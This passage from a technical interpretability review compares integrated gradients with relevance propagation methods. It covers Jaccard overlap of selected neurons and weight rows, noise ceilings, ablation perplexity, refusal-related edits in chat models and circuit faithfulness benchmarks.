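Integrated gradients (IG) and relevance propagation (LRP) shared 44 of their top 50 neurons for subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b. For refusals in four chat models, the methods' lists of the top 1 percent of weight rows had a Jaccard overlap of only 3 to 6 percent, meaning the share of rows on either list that were on both. We need a common scale before comparing these results, because the first is a count and the lists differ in length by a factor of 75 or more.

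### Reading a Jaccard overlap

The Jaccard overlap J of two sets is the number of items they share divided by the number in either. If each set has k items and they share m, the two sets together contain 2k − m different items, so

J = m / (2k − m)

and the fraction of each set that the other also contains is

m / k = 2J / (1 + J)

This fraction is larger than J unless the sets are identical or have nothing in common. Two sets that share half their items have a J of 0.33, and two that share two thirds have a J of 0.5. When the overlap is small, the shared fraction is nearly twice J. If the sets differ in size, the second formula gives the shared items as a fraction of the average size, and J cannot exceed the smaller size divided by the larger.

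Random sets also overlap. If two random sets each contain a fraction p of all items, they share about p² of the total and together cover about 2p − p², so their expected J is about p / (2 − p). This is 0.18 for sets of 30 percent and 0.005 for sets of 1 percent. A J of 0.18 is therefore the chance level at 30 percent, but 35 times the chance level at 1 percent. To compare overlaps across set sizes, we can calculate agreement beyond chance as (s − p) / (1 − p), where s is the fraction of each set that is also in the other. It is 0 on average for random sets and 1 for identical ones.

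This chance level assumes that every item is equally likely to be selected. Overlap can be higher just because both methods select from the same layers. Suppose each method selects 30 percent of a network's rows, all at random from the same half of its layers. Each set then contains 60 percent of the rows in that half, and the expected J is 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43.

Two methods can hardly agree with each other more than each agrees with itself on new data, a limit called the noise ceiling. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) measured how well one method agrees with itself. They trained a sparse classifier on BERT's internal activations to tell AI-written from human text, and repeated the selection 15 times with different data splits and random seeds. They use "neuron" to mean any of the 9,216 coordinates of BERT's hidden states at one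 token, and each run kept fewer than 1 percent of these. For each of the six text generators they tested, two runs overlapped on average at a J of 0.67 to 0.76, compared with 0.003 to 0.005 by chance. Between a seventh and a fifth of the neurons selected in one run were therefore typically missing from another.

That ceiling is probably too high, because Blicharz and Grunwald chose their settings partly to maximise this overlap, and any two training sets from the same five-fold split share three quarters of their examples. The ceiling also differs between methods, so it has to be measured for each one.

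### Subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues selected their neurons with RelP and used IG to check that RelP's linear approximations had not distorted which neurons ranked highest. For IG, they moved the MLP activations in eight steps from their values on the counterfactual prompt to those on the actual prompt, and averaged the gradients. For RelP, they used a zero baseline and blocked the gradient from passing through other MLPs. Their description of IG does not mention blocking this gradient, so the two scores may differ in more ways than the averaging of gradients.

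They also compared RelP with two variants of itself. The table adds the Jaccard overlaps to their counts.

| Comparison | Shared in top 50 | J | Shared in top 1,024 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP and IG | 44 | 0.79 | not reported | |
| RelP with and without the block on other MLPs | 42 | 0.72 | 356 | 0.21 |
| RelP with zero and counterfactual baselines | 50 | 1.00 | 944 | 0.86 |

All these overlaps are far above chance. Random lists of 50 drawn from pythia-1b's 131,072 neurons would share 0.02 neurons on average, and lists of 1,024 would share 8. At the top of this list, RelP and IG overlap about as much as two versions of RelP that differ in one setting (44 and 42 neurons).

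The second row also shows that overlap can depend heavily on how many top neurons are compared. The two versions of RelP share 84 percent of their top 50 neurons but only 35 percent of their top 1,024. The overlap between IG and RelP might also fall in a longer list, so their 44 shared neurons are not evidence that the methods agree on the rest of the ranking.

The differences further down the lists had little effect on the model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues replaced the activations of the top 1,024 neurons from each version of RelP, together with those of the relevant attention heads, with averages. This removed 98 percent of the model's preference for the right verb with one list and 95 percent with the other. Swapping in activations from the other prompt of the pair removed 99 and 95 percent. The attention heads account for much of this, but the most important neurons are also near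 the top of both lists. With the original version of RelP, the first 16 neurons alone produced 52 percent of the effect that all 1,024 added to that of the heads in the averaging test, and 65 percent in the swapping test.

All 18 neurons in the final circuit rank in the top 35 under both RelP and IG. The RelP result is partly circular because Yao and colleagues took most of their 21 candidates from RelP's ranking. They picked the remaining few by hand with the help of another method, then pruned three. IG's ranking is better evidence because it was not the source of the candidates, although the researchers did consult it while generating them. Some of the 18 neurons oppose the correct verb, so both rankings presumably use the score's absolute value.

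Yao and colleagues did not rerun either method on a second sample of sentences, so the noise ceiling is unknown. The closest substitute is their comparison of checkpoints from training. At each checkpoint, they found the smallest set of RelP's top-ranked neurons at the subject noun that was at least 50 percent necessary and sufficient for agreement. The set had 41 neurons after 50,000 training steps and 31 at the end of training, with 29 in common. J is 0.67, and the maximum for sets of these sizes is 0.76. RelP and IG overlapped more on the same model than RelP did with itself across the two checkpoints, although the model had changed between those checkpoints.

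The setting also makes agreement more likely. Pythia-1b has no gated MLPs, so the half rule never applies, and the choice of baseline did not affect RelP's top 50. Because RelP's gradient skips other MLPs, a neuron's RelP score does not depend on the difference between an activation function's slope and its output-to-input ratio. The remaining sources of disagreement are frozen normalisation, frozen attention weights and any effects through later MLPs that IG includes. None of them removed more than six neurons from the top 50.

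### Agreement about which rows are unimportant

Eswar and colleagues first tested the methods on general language modelling. They scored every weight row by its contribution to the next-token loss on 128 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For LRP they used AttnLRP, and they ran IG with 16 steps from a zero baseline. They ranked the rows of the whole model together and compared the two methods' masks (sets of rows to zero), each covering 30 percent of the rows.

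The reported mean overlap between attribution methods, 0.63 to 0.68, overstates how well LRP and IG agree. It averages three pairs, two of which compare LRP or IG with a "consensus" ranking. That ranking is bound to resemble both methods because it is the average of their ranks. The full tables give the overlap between LRP and IG alone.

| Model | Attention rows | MLP rows |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.43 | 0.54 |
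| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 0.49 |

So the two methods share roughly 60 to 71 percent of the rows in these masks, when random masks would share 30 percent.

The tables do not show whether the masks hold the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked rows, but another result shows that they hold the lowest. On Llama 3.1 8B, Eswar and colleagues found that 65.9 percent of the rows in the consensus ranking's lowest 30 percent were also in the lowest 30 percent under both LRP and IG. A row near the bottom of both rankings is also near the bottom of their average, so this is effectively the fraction that LRP and IG share. It corresponds to a J of 0.49, in line with the 0.50 and 0.49 in the table. The overlap therefore measures how far the two methods agree on which rows can be removed from a model.

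The same calculation gives the overlap at other mask sizes.

| Lowest-ranked rows | Fraction shared | J | J by chance | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

J rises steadily as the masks grow, but nearly all of the increase is due to chance. At every mask size, the overlap between LRP and IG is about halfway between chance and complete agreement.

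Some of that agreement may arise because the two methods favor the same layers, not the same rows within each layer. Eswar and colleagues found that LRP and IG both assign most importance to early and middle layers, so their lowest-ranked rows probably cluster in the same late layers. Nobody has reported how much the two masks would overlap if each kept its number of rows per layer but the rows were chosen at random. That overlap would be a fairer chance level than 0.18.

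### How much of the disagreement is noise

Eswar and colleagues also measured how consistent each method's selections are when the passages change. They recomputed the scores with smaller subsets of the original 128 passages and with 128 passages from C4, a collection of web text. The figures below are for the lowest 30 percent of rows in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Comparison | LRP | IG |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 128 passages | 0.635 | 0.756 |
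| 32 and 128 passages | 0.768 | 0.864 |
| 64 and 128 passages | 0.856 | 0.915 |
| WikiText-2 and C4, 128 passages each | 0.646 | 0.773 |

The first row uses only eight passages, far fewer than the 128 behind the comparison between methods, so LRP's instability there doesn't show that its overlap of 0.49 with IG is mostly due to noise. In the last of the three WikiText rows, half of the 128 passages are in both samples, which inflates the overlap.

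A better ceiling would compare two separate samples of 128 passages. We can estimate it if each score is an average over passages that vary independently, with variance σ². Averages over two separate samples of 128 differ with a variance of 2σ²/128. The average over a subset of n passages differs from the average over all 128 with a variance of

σ² × (1/n − 1/128)

This equals σ²/128 for 64 passages and 3σ²/128 for 32. The overlap between separate samples should therefore fall between those two rows of the table, at about 0.77 to 0.86 for LRP and 0.86 to 0.91 for IG. If the two methods ranked neurons the same way apart from sampling noise, their overlap should be around 0.8. The observed overlap is only 0.49, so sampling noise does not explain most of the disagreement. The disagreement is also larger than the change in either method's list when the text switches from Wikipedia to web pages.

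A ranking can have high self-overlap and still be wrong, as two simpler methods show. Wanda scores a row by the size of its weights and inputs, and MeanActivation scores it by its average output. On Llama 3.1 8B, each had a self-overlap of at least J = 0.93 between 8 and 128 passages, and the two methods overlapped with each other at 0.91 on attention rows. Yet zeroing the lowest-ranked 30 percent of rows under either method destroyed the model, while zeroing IG's lowest 30 percent left it damaged but working.

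### Rows on both lists and rows on one

To test whether agreement between LRP and IG identifies dispensable rows, Eswar and colleagues zeroed different combinations of the rows each method ranked lowest. They measured the damage using perplexity (lower is better), which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

| Rows set to zero | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
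|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 18.6 |
| LRP's lowest 30% | 830 | 724 |
| IG's lowest 30% | 98 | 229 |
| Lowest 30% by average rank (consensus) | 66 | 187 |
| Average of LRP's ranks and shuffled IG ranks | 119 | 276 |
| In the lowest 30% of both methods | 10.7 | 20.9 |
| In LRP's lowest 30% but not IG's | 28.0 | 63.1 |
| In IG's lowest 30% but not LRP's | 28.3 | 41.7 |
| Random rows, as many per layer as LRP's mask | 459 | 649 |
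| Random rows, as many per layer as IG's mask | 1,301 | 3,239 |

Removing rows on both lists appears to do almost no harm to the model, perhaps partly because there are fewer of them. Eswar and colleagues do not report the sizes of the intersection and single-method masks, but the shared fraction of 0.66 implies that the intersection contains about 20 percent of all rows in Llama 3.1 8B, and each single-method mask about 10 percent.

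Set sizes matter even more for their claim that rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger causal signal than the agreed rows. They base this on two tests. The LRP-only mask did less damage than the consensus mask when both held low-ranked rows (perplexity of 28.0 against 66 on Llama), and more damage when both held high-ranked rows. But the LRP-only mask should be only a third as large as the consensus mask. A consensus mask of 10 percent raises perplexity to 16.2 on Llama and 28.8 on Qwen, compared with 28.0 and 63.1 for the LRP-only mask. At equal size, then, the low-ranked LRP-only rows look less dispensable than the consensus rows, unless the researchers topped up the LRP-only mask to 30 percent, which their description does not suggest.

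In the test with high-ranked rows, Qwen's perplexity was 159,199 with the mask of rows that appear on both lists and 28 million with the consensus mask. A model that guessed uniformly among the roughly 152,000 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 152,000. Both masks had therefore destroyed the model, and the difference between their perplexities has little meaning. Eswar and colleagues nevertheless take the lower figure to mean that the intersection failed to find important rows.

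The perplexity of 10.7 after zeroing the intersection is puzzlingly low. The 5 percent of rows with the lowest consensus ranks should nearly all be in the intersection, because a row with such a low average must rank low under both methods. Zeroing only those rows raises Llama's perplexity to 12.6, so zeroing the whole intersection, about four times as many rows, should raise it at least as much. The intersection mask may have been smaller than the shared fraction implies. Zeroing the additional rows may also have offset some of the damage, since perplexity does not always rise with mask size. On Llama 3.2 3B, the consensus mask raised perplexity to 323 at 15 percent but only to 75 at 25 percent.

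LRP's lowest 30 percent consists of the rows it shares with IG and the rows only LRP ranks that low. Removing the shared rows leaves Llama's perplexity at 10.7, removing the LRP-only rows raises it to 28.0, and removing both groups raises it to 830. If we take these figures at face value, removing both groups does far more damage than the two separate removals combined. This may be because rows in each group can compensate for the loss of rows in the other.

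The last two lines of the table separate the choice of rows from the choice of layers. On Llama, removing the rows IG chose did much less damage than removing random rows from the same layers (98 against 1,301). With LRP, removing random rows did less damage than removing the rows it chose (459 against 830), and the same was true on Qwen by a smaller margin. So a low LRP ranking seems to have been useful mainly for identifying layers that can spare rows.

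### Refusals

For the refusal experiment, Eswar and colleagues changed the target metric to the difference between the logits of tokens that typically begin a refusal and those that typically begin a compliant answer. They scored each row on harmful prompts and matched benign ones, and looked for rows that pushed the model towards compliance more strongly on the harmful prompts. Zeroing these rows, except those important for language in general, made the models refuse harmful requests more often.

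Across four models and five categories of harm, the top 1 percent of rows under LRP and the top 1 percent under IG had a J of 0.030 to 0.059. By the formula above, this means each list shares about 6 to 11 of every 100 rows with the other. Eswar and colleagues describe the overlap as 3 to 6 of every 100 top-ranked rows, but that is the shared fraction of the two lists combined. On Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1 percent contains 13,763 rows, and the two lists share about 1,530 of them for hate-related prompts. Two random lists of that size would share about 138.

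Both methods nevertheless produced working edits, raising the refusal rate on the same model and category from 49 percent to 82 percent with LRP and 84 percent with IG. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning many different sets of rows can produce it.

The overlap figures compare lists that each contain 1 percent of the rows, but the researchers chose the size of each edit separately to make it work as well as possible. The figures therefore don't measure the overlap between the actual edits. For hate-related prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, the LRP edit zeroed 2 percent of all rows and the IG edit zeroed 0.5 percent. The Jaccard index J for those two masks could be at most 0.25, even if the larger mask contained all of the smaller one. Only two of the 20 combinations of model and category had LRP and IG edits of equal size, and those edits each zeroed 5 percent of the rows.

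The choice of rows matters, at least for LRP. Eswar and colleagues replaced each LRP mask on Llama 3.1 8B with random masks that had as many rows in each layer as the original. For hate-related prompts, the refusal rate was 27 percent with the random masks and 81 percent with the LRP mask. For medical prompts, the rates were 0.3 and 77 percent. They did not run this layer-matched control for IG.

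No one zeroed only the roughly 1,500 shared rows, or only the rows unique to one list. Without such tests, we cannot rule out that a small set of shared rows causes much of both effects, rather than two separate sets each being sufficient.

The two methods favour different depths, but this explains only a small part of the low overlap. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 9 percent of LRP's top rows for hate-related prompts were in the first third of the layers, 47 percent in the middle third and 44 percent in the last. For IG, the figures were about 40, 37 and 23 percent. With these proportions, the lists could still share up to 69 percent of their rows (9 from the first third, 37 from the middle and 23 from the last), but they share 11 percent.

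These lists have no noise ceiling. This gap is more serious than in the language-modelling test because the scores come from only 64 pairs of prompts per category, and shorter lists tend to be less stable. In the language-modelling test on Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap between the rows LRP selected using 8 passages and those it selected using 128 was 0.64 for the lowest-scoring 30 percent of rows but 0.51 for the lowest 10 percent.

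On Qwen3-8B, the top 1 percent of neurons LRP selected for hate and the top 1 percent it selected for crime overlapped at a J of 0.445. Its lists for medical and legal prompts overlapped at 0.287. The LRP and IG lists for hate overlapped at only 0.049, even though both methods used the same prompts. LRP's list for hate was therefore much closer to its own list for crime than to IG's list for hate, which would be very unlikely if the scores were mostly noise. Eswar and colleagues found the same pattern on Llama 3.1 8B, but the overlaps were smaller, so the argument is weaker there.

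### Possible reasons for the contrast

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the overlap.

| | Subject-verb agreement | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron at a token position | Weight row |
| List | Top 50 | Top 1%, or 3,768 to 13,763 rows |
| LRP version | RelP, frozen attention weights | AttnLRP |
| IG baseline and steps | Counterfactual, 8 | Zero, 16 |
| Score | Contribution on the actual prompt | Harmful minus benign |
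| Model | Pythia-1b, plain MLPs | Four chat models, gated MLPs |

The drop in J from 0.49 for language modelling to about 0.05 for refusal could be largely due to the shorter list, because moderately correlated rankings usually agree less about the extremes than about a broad group. The Spearman correlation (the correlation between ranks) of LRP and IG over all rows of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.65 for language modelling. A rough model treats the two scores as a pair of normally distributed variables with that rank correlation. Under this model, masks of 30 percent would share 61 percent of their rows, close to the observed 66, but lists of 1 percent would share only about 24 percent, for a J of 0.13.

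The top 50 neurons in pythia-1b are an even smaller share of the model, less than 0.04 percent of its neurons, so the same reasoning predicts a lower overlap there, but the measured overlap is higher. This suggests that a few neurons score far above the rest, so that moderate changes to the scores can't push them off the list. Consistent with this, the two versions of RelP agreed much better on the top 50 than on the top 1,024. In the language-modelling rows, however, J was higher for longer lists.

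Subtracting a row's score on benign prompts from its score on harmful prompts can remove part of what the two methods agree on. Suppose that on harmful prompts, 40 percent of the variance in a row's score reflects its general importance, 25 percent its role in refusal, and 35 percent an error specific to the method. LRP and IG share the first two parts, so their scores have a correlation of 0.65. Subtracting the benign score cancels the general importance. If the errors on the two kinds of prompt are independent, their variances add up to 70 percent of the original variance, and the correlation falls to 25/95, or 0.26. If a method makes the same error on both kinds of prompt, the subtraction cancels the error too, and the correlation rises instead. Eswar and colleagues did not publish the overlap before the subtraction, although they had to compute the unsubtracted scores to get the difference.

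The moderate overlap of 0.49 for language modelling was measured on the lowest-ranked, most dispensable rows, while the overlaps for agreement and refusal were measured on the highest-ranked rows. The 0.49 therefore cannot serve as a midpoint between the other two results. Measuring the overlap for the top 30 percent of the language-modelling scores, or better the top 1 percent, would show whether LRP and IG disagree about important rows even when refusal is not involved.

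Counting gate and up rows separately can hide agreement about neurons, because one method may select a neuron's gate row while the other selects its up row. Both refusal lists could be converted to neurons by merging these rows, without new model runs, though attention and down-projection rows would have to stay separate. The conversion alone could bring the refusal result close to 0.79 only if most of LRP's gate and up rows had their partner on IG's list.

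The two experiments used different attention rules for LRP and different baselines for IG. Neither ran both versions of LRP on the same behaviour. The RelP results make the baseline an unlikely cause in pythia-1b, but this does not apply to IG or to gated models.

The low overlap for refusal held in all four chat models and all five harm categories, so it isn't specific to one model or set of prompts. But all four models have gated MLPs, and the only model with a measured neuron overlap has plain ones, so comparing the results changes the model, the architecture and the task at once. Neither group has run RelP and IG on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which would keep the task and change the architecture.

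An earlier checkpoint of Pythia-1b could be used to test whether the overlap is high because the behaviour is concentrated in a few neurons. After 2,000 training steps, the model already gets agreement right on 99 percent of the test pairs, but the behaviour is spread over many more neurons than at the end of training. The top 16 neurons provide only 12 percent of what the full 1,024 add to the heads on the first test, compared with 52 percent at the end of training. If concentration is the reason, IG and RelP should share far fewer of their top 50 neurons at the earlier checkpoint. Yao and colleagues report the overlap only for the final checkpoint, although another IG run would take only minutes.

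## How well each method predicts the effect of an intervention

If integrated gradients (IG) and relevance propagation (LRP) both estimate patching effects, we can score each against the measured effects. A gap in accuracy would show that the methods make different errors, but not that they estimate different quantities, since one may estimate the same quantity less accurately. Equally accurate methods can also make different errors, and they can disagree more when their accuracy is lower. If both sets of scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the patching effects, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.8. If both have a correlation of 0.6, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

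Few studies directly test how well each method predicts the effect of an intervention. Most instead keep a method's top-ranked components, ablate everything else and check whether the model still behaves as before.

### Correlation with measured patching effects

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and gradient × activation with measured patching effects on indirect object identification. Given a sentence such as *After Tom and Mary went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to*, the model should continue with *Mary*. They built 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swap roles, and used the difference between the names' logits as the target metric. They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs in eight models. Each cell of the table gives the correlation for gradient × activation first, then the correlation for RelP.

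| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.75, 0.97 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.67, 0.88 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01, 0.96 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.74, 0.85 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.73, 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.87 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72, 0.98 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.68, 0.92 |
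| Qwen2-7B | 0.47, 0.62 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.23, 0.55 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.39, 0.77 |

RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gains are largest for MLP outputs, where gradient × activation does very badly in the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 small, its estimates are especially poor for the first MLP, which works as an extension of the token embedding. Pearson correlations give the most weight to large values, so one badly estimated layer may account for much of the gap. RelP is much less accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. Gated MLPs alone can't explain this, because Qwen2-0.5B also has them and RelP's correlation there is 0.98.

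The version of RelP behind these figures did not freeze the attention weights. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list that rule for transformers, but they did not apply it in any of the eight models. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, their backward pass differed from an ordinary gradient only in treating the normalisation divisor and the activation ratios as constants. The correlations are therefore good evidence for those two rules but not for freezing attention, which Yao and colleagues did when they found the overlap of 44 neurons.

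The correlations also concern whole MLP outputs, each summed into a single number. If **w**ⱼ is the output vector of neuron j and **ρ** holds the propagation coefficients for the output's coordinates, the RelP score of the whole output is

Σⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ) × (**w**ⱼ · **ρ**)

and each term is the RelP score of one neuron. A high correlation shows that these sums are about right, but the terms could still be wrong. If two neurons in a layer have effects of 0.5 and 0.1, and RelP scores them 0.1 and 0.5, the sum is correct and the ranking is reversed.

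This comparison did not include IG. Marks and colleagues found evidence that IG also improves on the plain gradient, but they tested mostly sparse autoencoder features. The two studies used different units and tasks, and neither compared IG with RelP on neurons. A direct comparison on a sample of 1,000 neurons in pythia-1b would take 17 to 33 minutes of patching, at the one to two seconds per intervention that Yao and colleagues reported.

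### Circuit faithfulness and circuit completeness

A circuit, in the tests that follow, is a set of components that researchers keep while ablating all the others. Arora and colleagues ablate a component by setting it to its mean activation over a dataset. Let m(C) be the average metric when only the circuit C is intact, m(rest) the metric when only the components outside C are intact, m(all) the metric of the whole model and m(none) the metric with every component ablated. Then

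circuit faithfulness = [m(C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

circuit completeness = [m(rest) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (The second name is unfortunate. It has nothing to do with the property that attribution scores add up to the output, and here lower is better.)

The two measures can disagree sharply. In the earlier example of two redundant neurons, where the metric is min(1, g + u), the circuit containing only g has a faithfulness of 1, because g alone raises the metric to its maximum. Its completeness is also 1, the worst possible score, because u does the same without g. If the metric is g × u, the same circuit scores 0 on both measures.

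Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used these measures to compare RelP with ten-step IG on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They selected circuits on 300 examples and tested them on 100 others. Like Marks and colleagues, they excluded the first third of each circuit from the evaluation, because early components often respond to particular words that may not recur in the test set. For circuits of sparse autoencoder features, the two methods were about equally faithful. RelP did better on circuits of "neurons", and on feature circuits without the nodes representing the autoencoders' reconstruction errors in attention and MLP layers.

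In this experiment, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. These "neurons" were probably coordinates of the layers' outputs, not activations inside the MLP. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work made its comparisons with MLP outputs, and they found much smaller neuron circuits, which is consistent with this explanation.

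Their own test used Llama 3.1 8B and four sentence templates, ranging from *The parents are* to sentences with a relative clause or a prepositional phrase between subject and verb. For each template, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of prompts, kept those with the highest average scores, and evaluated the resulting circuit on 40 held-out pairs. IG used ten backward passes per example and RelP used one. About 200 neurons chosen by RelP were enough for nearly perfect circuit faithfulness and completeness, while IG needed more neurons to do as well.

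RelP kept this advantage without counterfactual prompts. When Arora and colleagues computed both scores from a zero baseline, RelP again needed fewer neurons than IG, whether they ablated the remaining neurons to their means or to zero. With zero ablation, the baseline of the scores matches the ablation in the test, so a mismatch between the two can't fully explain IG's weaker result. RelP also did better on MLP outputs and slightly better on autoencoder features of those outputs, but not on features of the residual stream.

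They then scored connections between neurons, starting from the top 1,000 neurons and up to 500,000 candidate connections per example. For IG, they used the version that moves the input. RelP circuits reached more than 80 percent faithfulness with about 100,000 connections, and were more faithful than IG circuits at every size. This held only when RelP's gradient could not pass through the MLPs between the two neurons. Without that block, a connection's score includes indirect effects, which the test removes along with the intermediate connections.

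RelP's success in Llama is surprising, because in gated models the half rule can reduce a neuron's score to a half or a quarter of its effect. But such an error changes the circuit only if it moves a neuron across the selection cut-off, and testing the whole circuit does not detect errors in the scores of the neurons kept. Arora and colleagues did not patch neurons one at a time, so their result shows which method found the better set of neurons, but not which estimated individual effects more accurately.

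### A benchmark of heads and MLPs

Arora and colleagues also ran RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public collection of tests for methods that find circuits. The benchmark's components are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so it doesn't test how well a method ranks neurons. The researchers scored the connections between components, called edges, and ablated an edge by replacing its activation with the one from a counterfactual prompt. The error is the average distance between circuit faithfulness and 1 across all circuit sizes, so 0 is perfect.

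The table gives the results for Llama 3.1. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies gradient × activation to edges. The two EAP-IG methods average the gradient, one while varying the inputs and the other while varying the activations.

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
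| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Arora and colleagues call RelP the best-performing method on the benchmark, but its average ties with plain EAP's to two decimals. All four methods are almost perfect on the first two tasks, so the differences between their averages come mainly from the three sets of multiple-choice questions. EAP-IG-activations falls behind only on the two sets from ARC, a collection of school science questions.

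The figure of 0.08 in the RelP row may come from a hybrid that also averages over several steps, because Arora and colleagues substituted RelP's backward pass into both EAP and EAP-IG-inputs and reported whichever variant did best, without saying which. They took the figures for the existing methods from the benchmark's original publication, so those figures did not benefit from the same choice between variants.

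### A comparison with the opposite result

The later *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora et al.) tests many more methods on the same benchmark, but ranks the heads and MLP blocks themselves. It covers 12 combinations of model and task, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. In this comparison, IG interpolates the inputs. Expected Gradients, a related method, takes less compute because it evaluates the gradient at one random point on the path for each example and averages over examples.

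Arora and colleagues' main measure, CPR, is the average circuit faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. Random rankings score about 0.25. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because removing components that push against the right answer increases the logit difference. This raises CPR, whereas it lowered the score on the previous measure. CPR also mostly reflects large circuits. They therefore added "compactness", the fraction of examples on which the circuit still scores the right answer above the wrong one, averaged so that small circuits count for more.

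| Method | Backward passes per example | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 1 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP+QK | 1 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| IG, 5 steps | 5 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| IG, 10 steps | 10 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| IG, 30 steps | 30 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 1.31 | 0.46 |

RelP matched or beat IG in the earlier tests, but here it is far behind ten-step IG on both measures. AttnLRP, the version of LRP that also passes relevance to the attention weights, is level with IG on CPR and slightly behind on compactness. The gap between the two versions of LRP is much wider than the gap between AttnLRP and IG.

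The scores for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification help reconcile this table with the high correlations in the first. RelP with frozen attention scores 0.25, no better than random. RelP+QK, which lets the gradient through to the queries and keys, scores 1.41. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues obtained their correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 on this model and task without freezing the attention weights, so their version resembles RelP+QK. Freezing would lower the score this much if earlier components matter here mainly by changing where later heads attend. However, freezing helps on the same task in Llama 3.1 8B, where RelP scores 1.11 and RelP+QK only 0.41.

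For arithmetic in Llama, RelP's edge circuits had an error of 0.00, while its rankings of heads and MLPs had a CPR of about 0.35. This contrast is harder to explain because the unit, the measure and possibly the variant of RelP all differed between the two tests.

When the goal is an average score over hundreds of examples, Expected Gradients can estimate IG's path integral with one backward pass per example, and on this benchmark it did so without losing accuracy. RelP's need for only one backward pass is therefore a weaker reason to prefer it.

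Arora and colleagues compared IG with AttnLRP on single MLP neurons but did not run RelP. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on four subject-verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks, allowing each method up to 5,000 backward passes. AttnLRP found better large circuits, with a higher CPR on all eight tasks (1.63 on average, compared with 1.47 for ten-step IG). IG found better small circuits, with higher compactness on all eight (0.60 on average, compared with 0.54 for AttnLRP).

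Both attribution methods have a much lower CPR than the best available ranking, which the Matryoshka method learns by gradient descent. At each training step, this method draws a random circuit size, partly ablates the lower-ranked neurons, and adjusts its scores to preserve the right answer. Its average CPR on the eight neuron tasks is 6.2, about four times that of either attribution method. Its compactness with the default settings is 0.56, which is lower than IG's.

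### Why exact patching effects can lose

IG that moves one neuron at a time equals the patching effect, but numerical error is not a general explanation for why it could lose to RelP. In the Matryoshka results, even measured patching effects did not give the best ranking. Arora and colleagues also ranked heads and MLPs by these effects, and on the benchmark's test set this ranking had an average CPR 0.15 lower than that of ten-step IG.

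The reason is that a circuit test ablates many components at once. Suppose the metric is

m = min(1, g + u) + 0.3h

where g, u and h are three neurons with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. The full metric is 1.3. Patching h alone lowers it by 0.3, while patching g or u alone changes nothing, so exact patching effects rank h first and leave the other two tied at zero. IG that moves all three together scores g and u at 0.5 each and h at 0.3. RelP gives the same scores if it treats the cap as an activation function.

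| Ranking | Circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching effects, top 1 | h | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Joint IG or RelP, top 1 | g | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Patching effects, top 2 | h, g | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Joint IG or RelP, top 2 | g, u | 0.77 | 0.23 |

With one neuron, RelP's circuit is more faithful than the circuit chosen by exact effects, because RelP's scores differ from those effects. With two neurons, the circuit chosen by exact effects is more faithful. The pattern is the opposite for completeness, where exact effects give the better circuit with one neuron and RelP does with two. A method can therefore score better on a circuit test at one size or on one measure without estimating anything more accurately.

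Patching in the opposite direction fails even more clearly. When the Matryoshka study ranked components by the effect of inserting one ordinary activation into the counterfactual run, the average CPR was only 0.01 higher than for random rankings. If the metric is a product such as g × u and both factors start at zero, restoring only one leaves the metric at zero, even though the behaviour depends on both.

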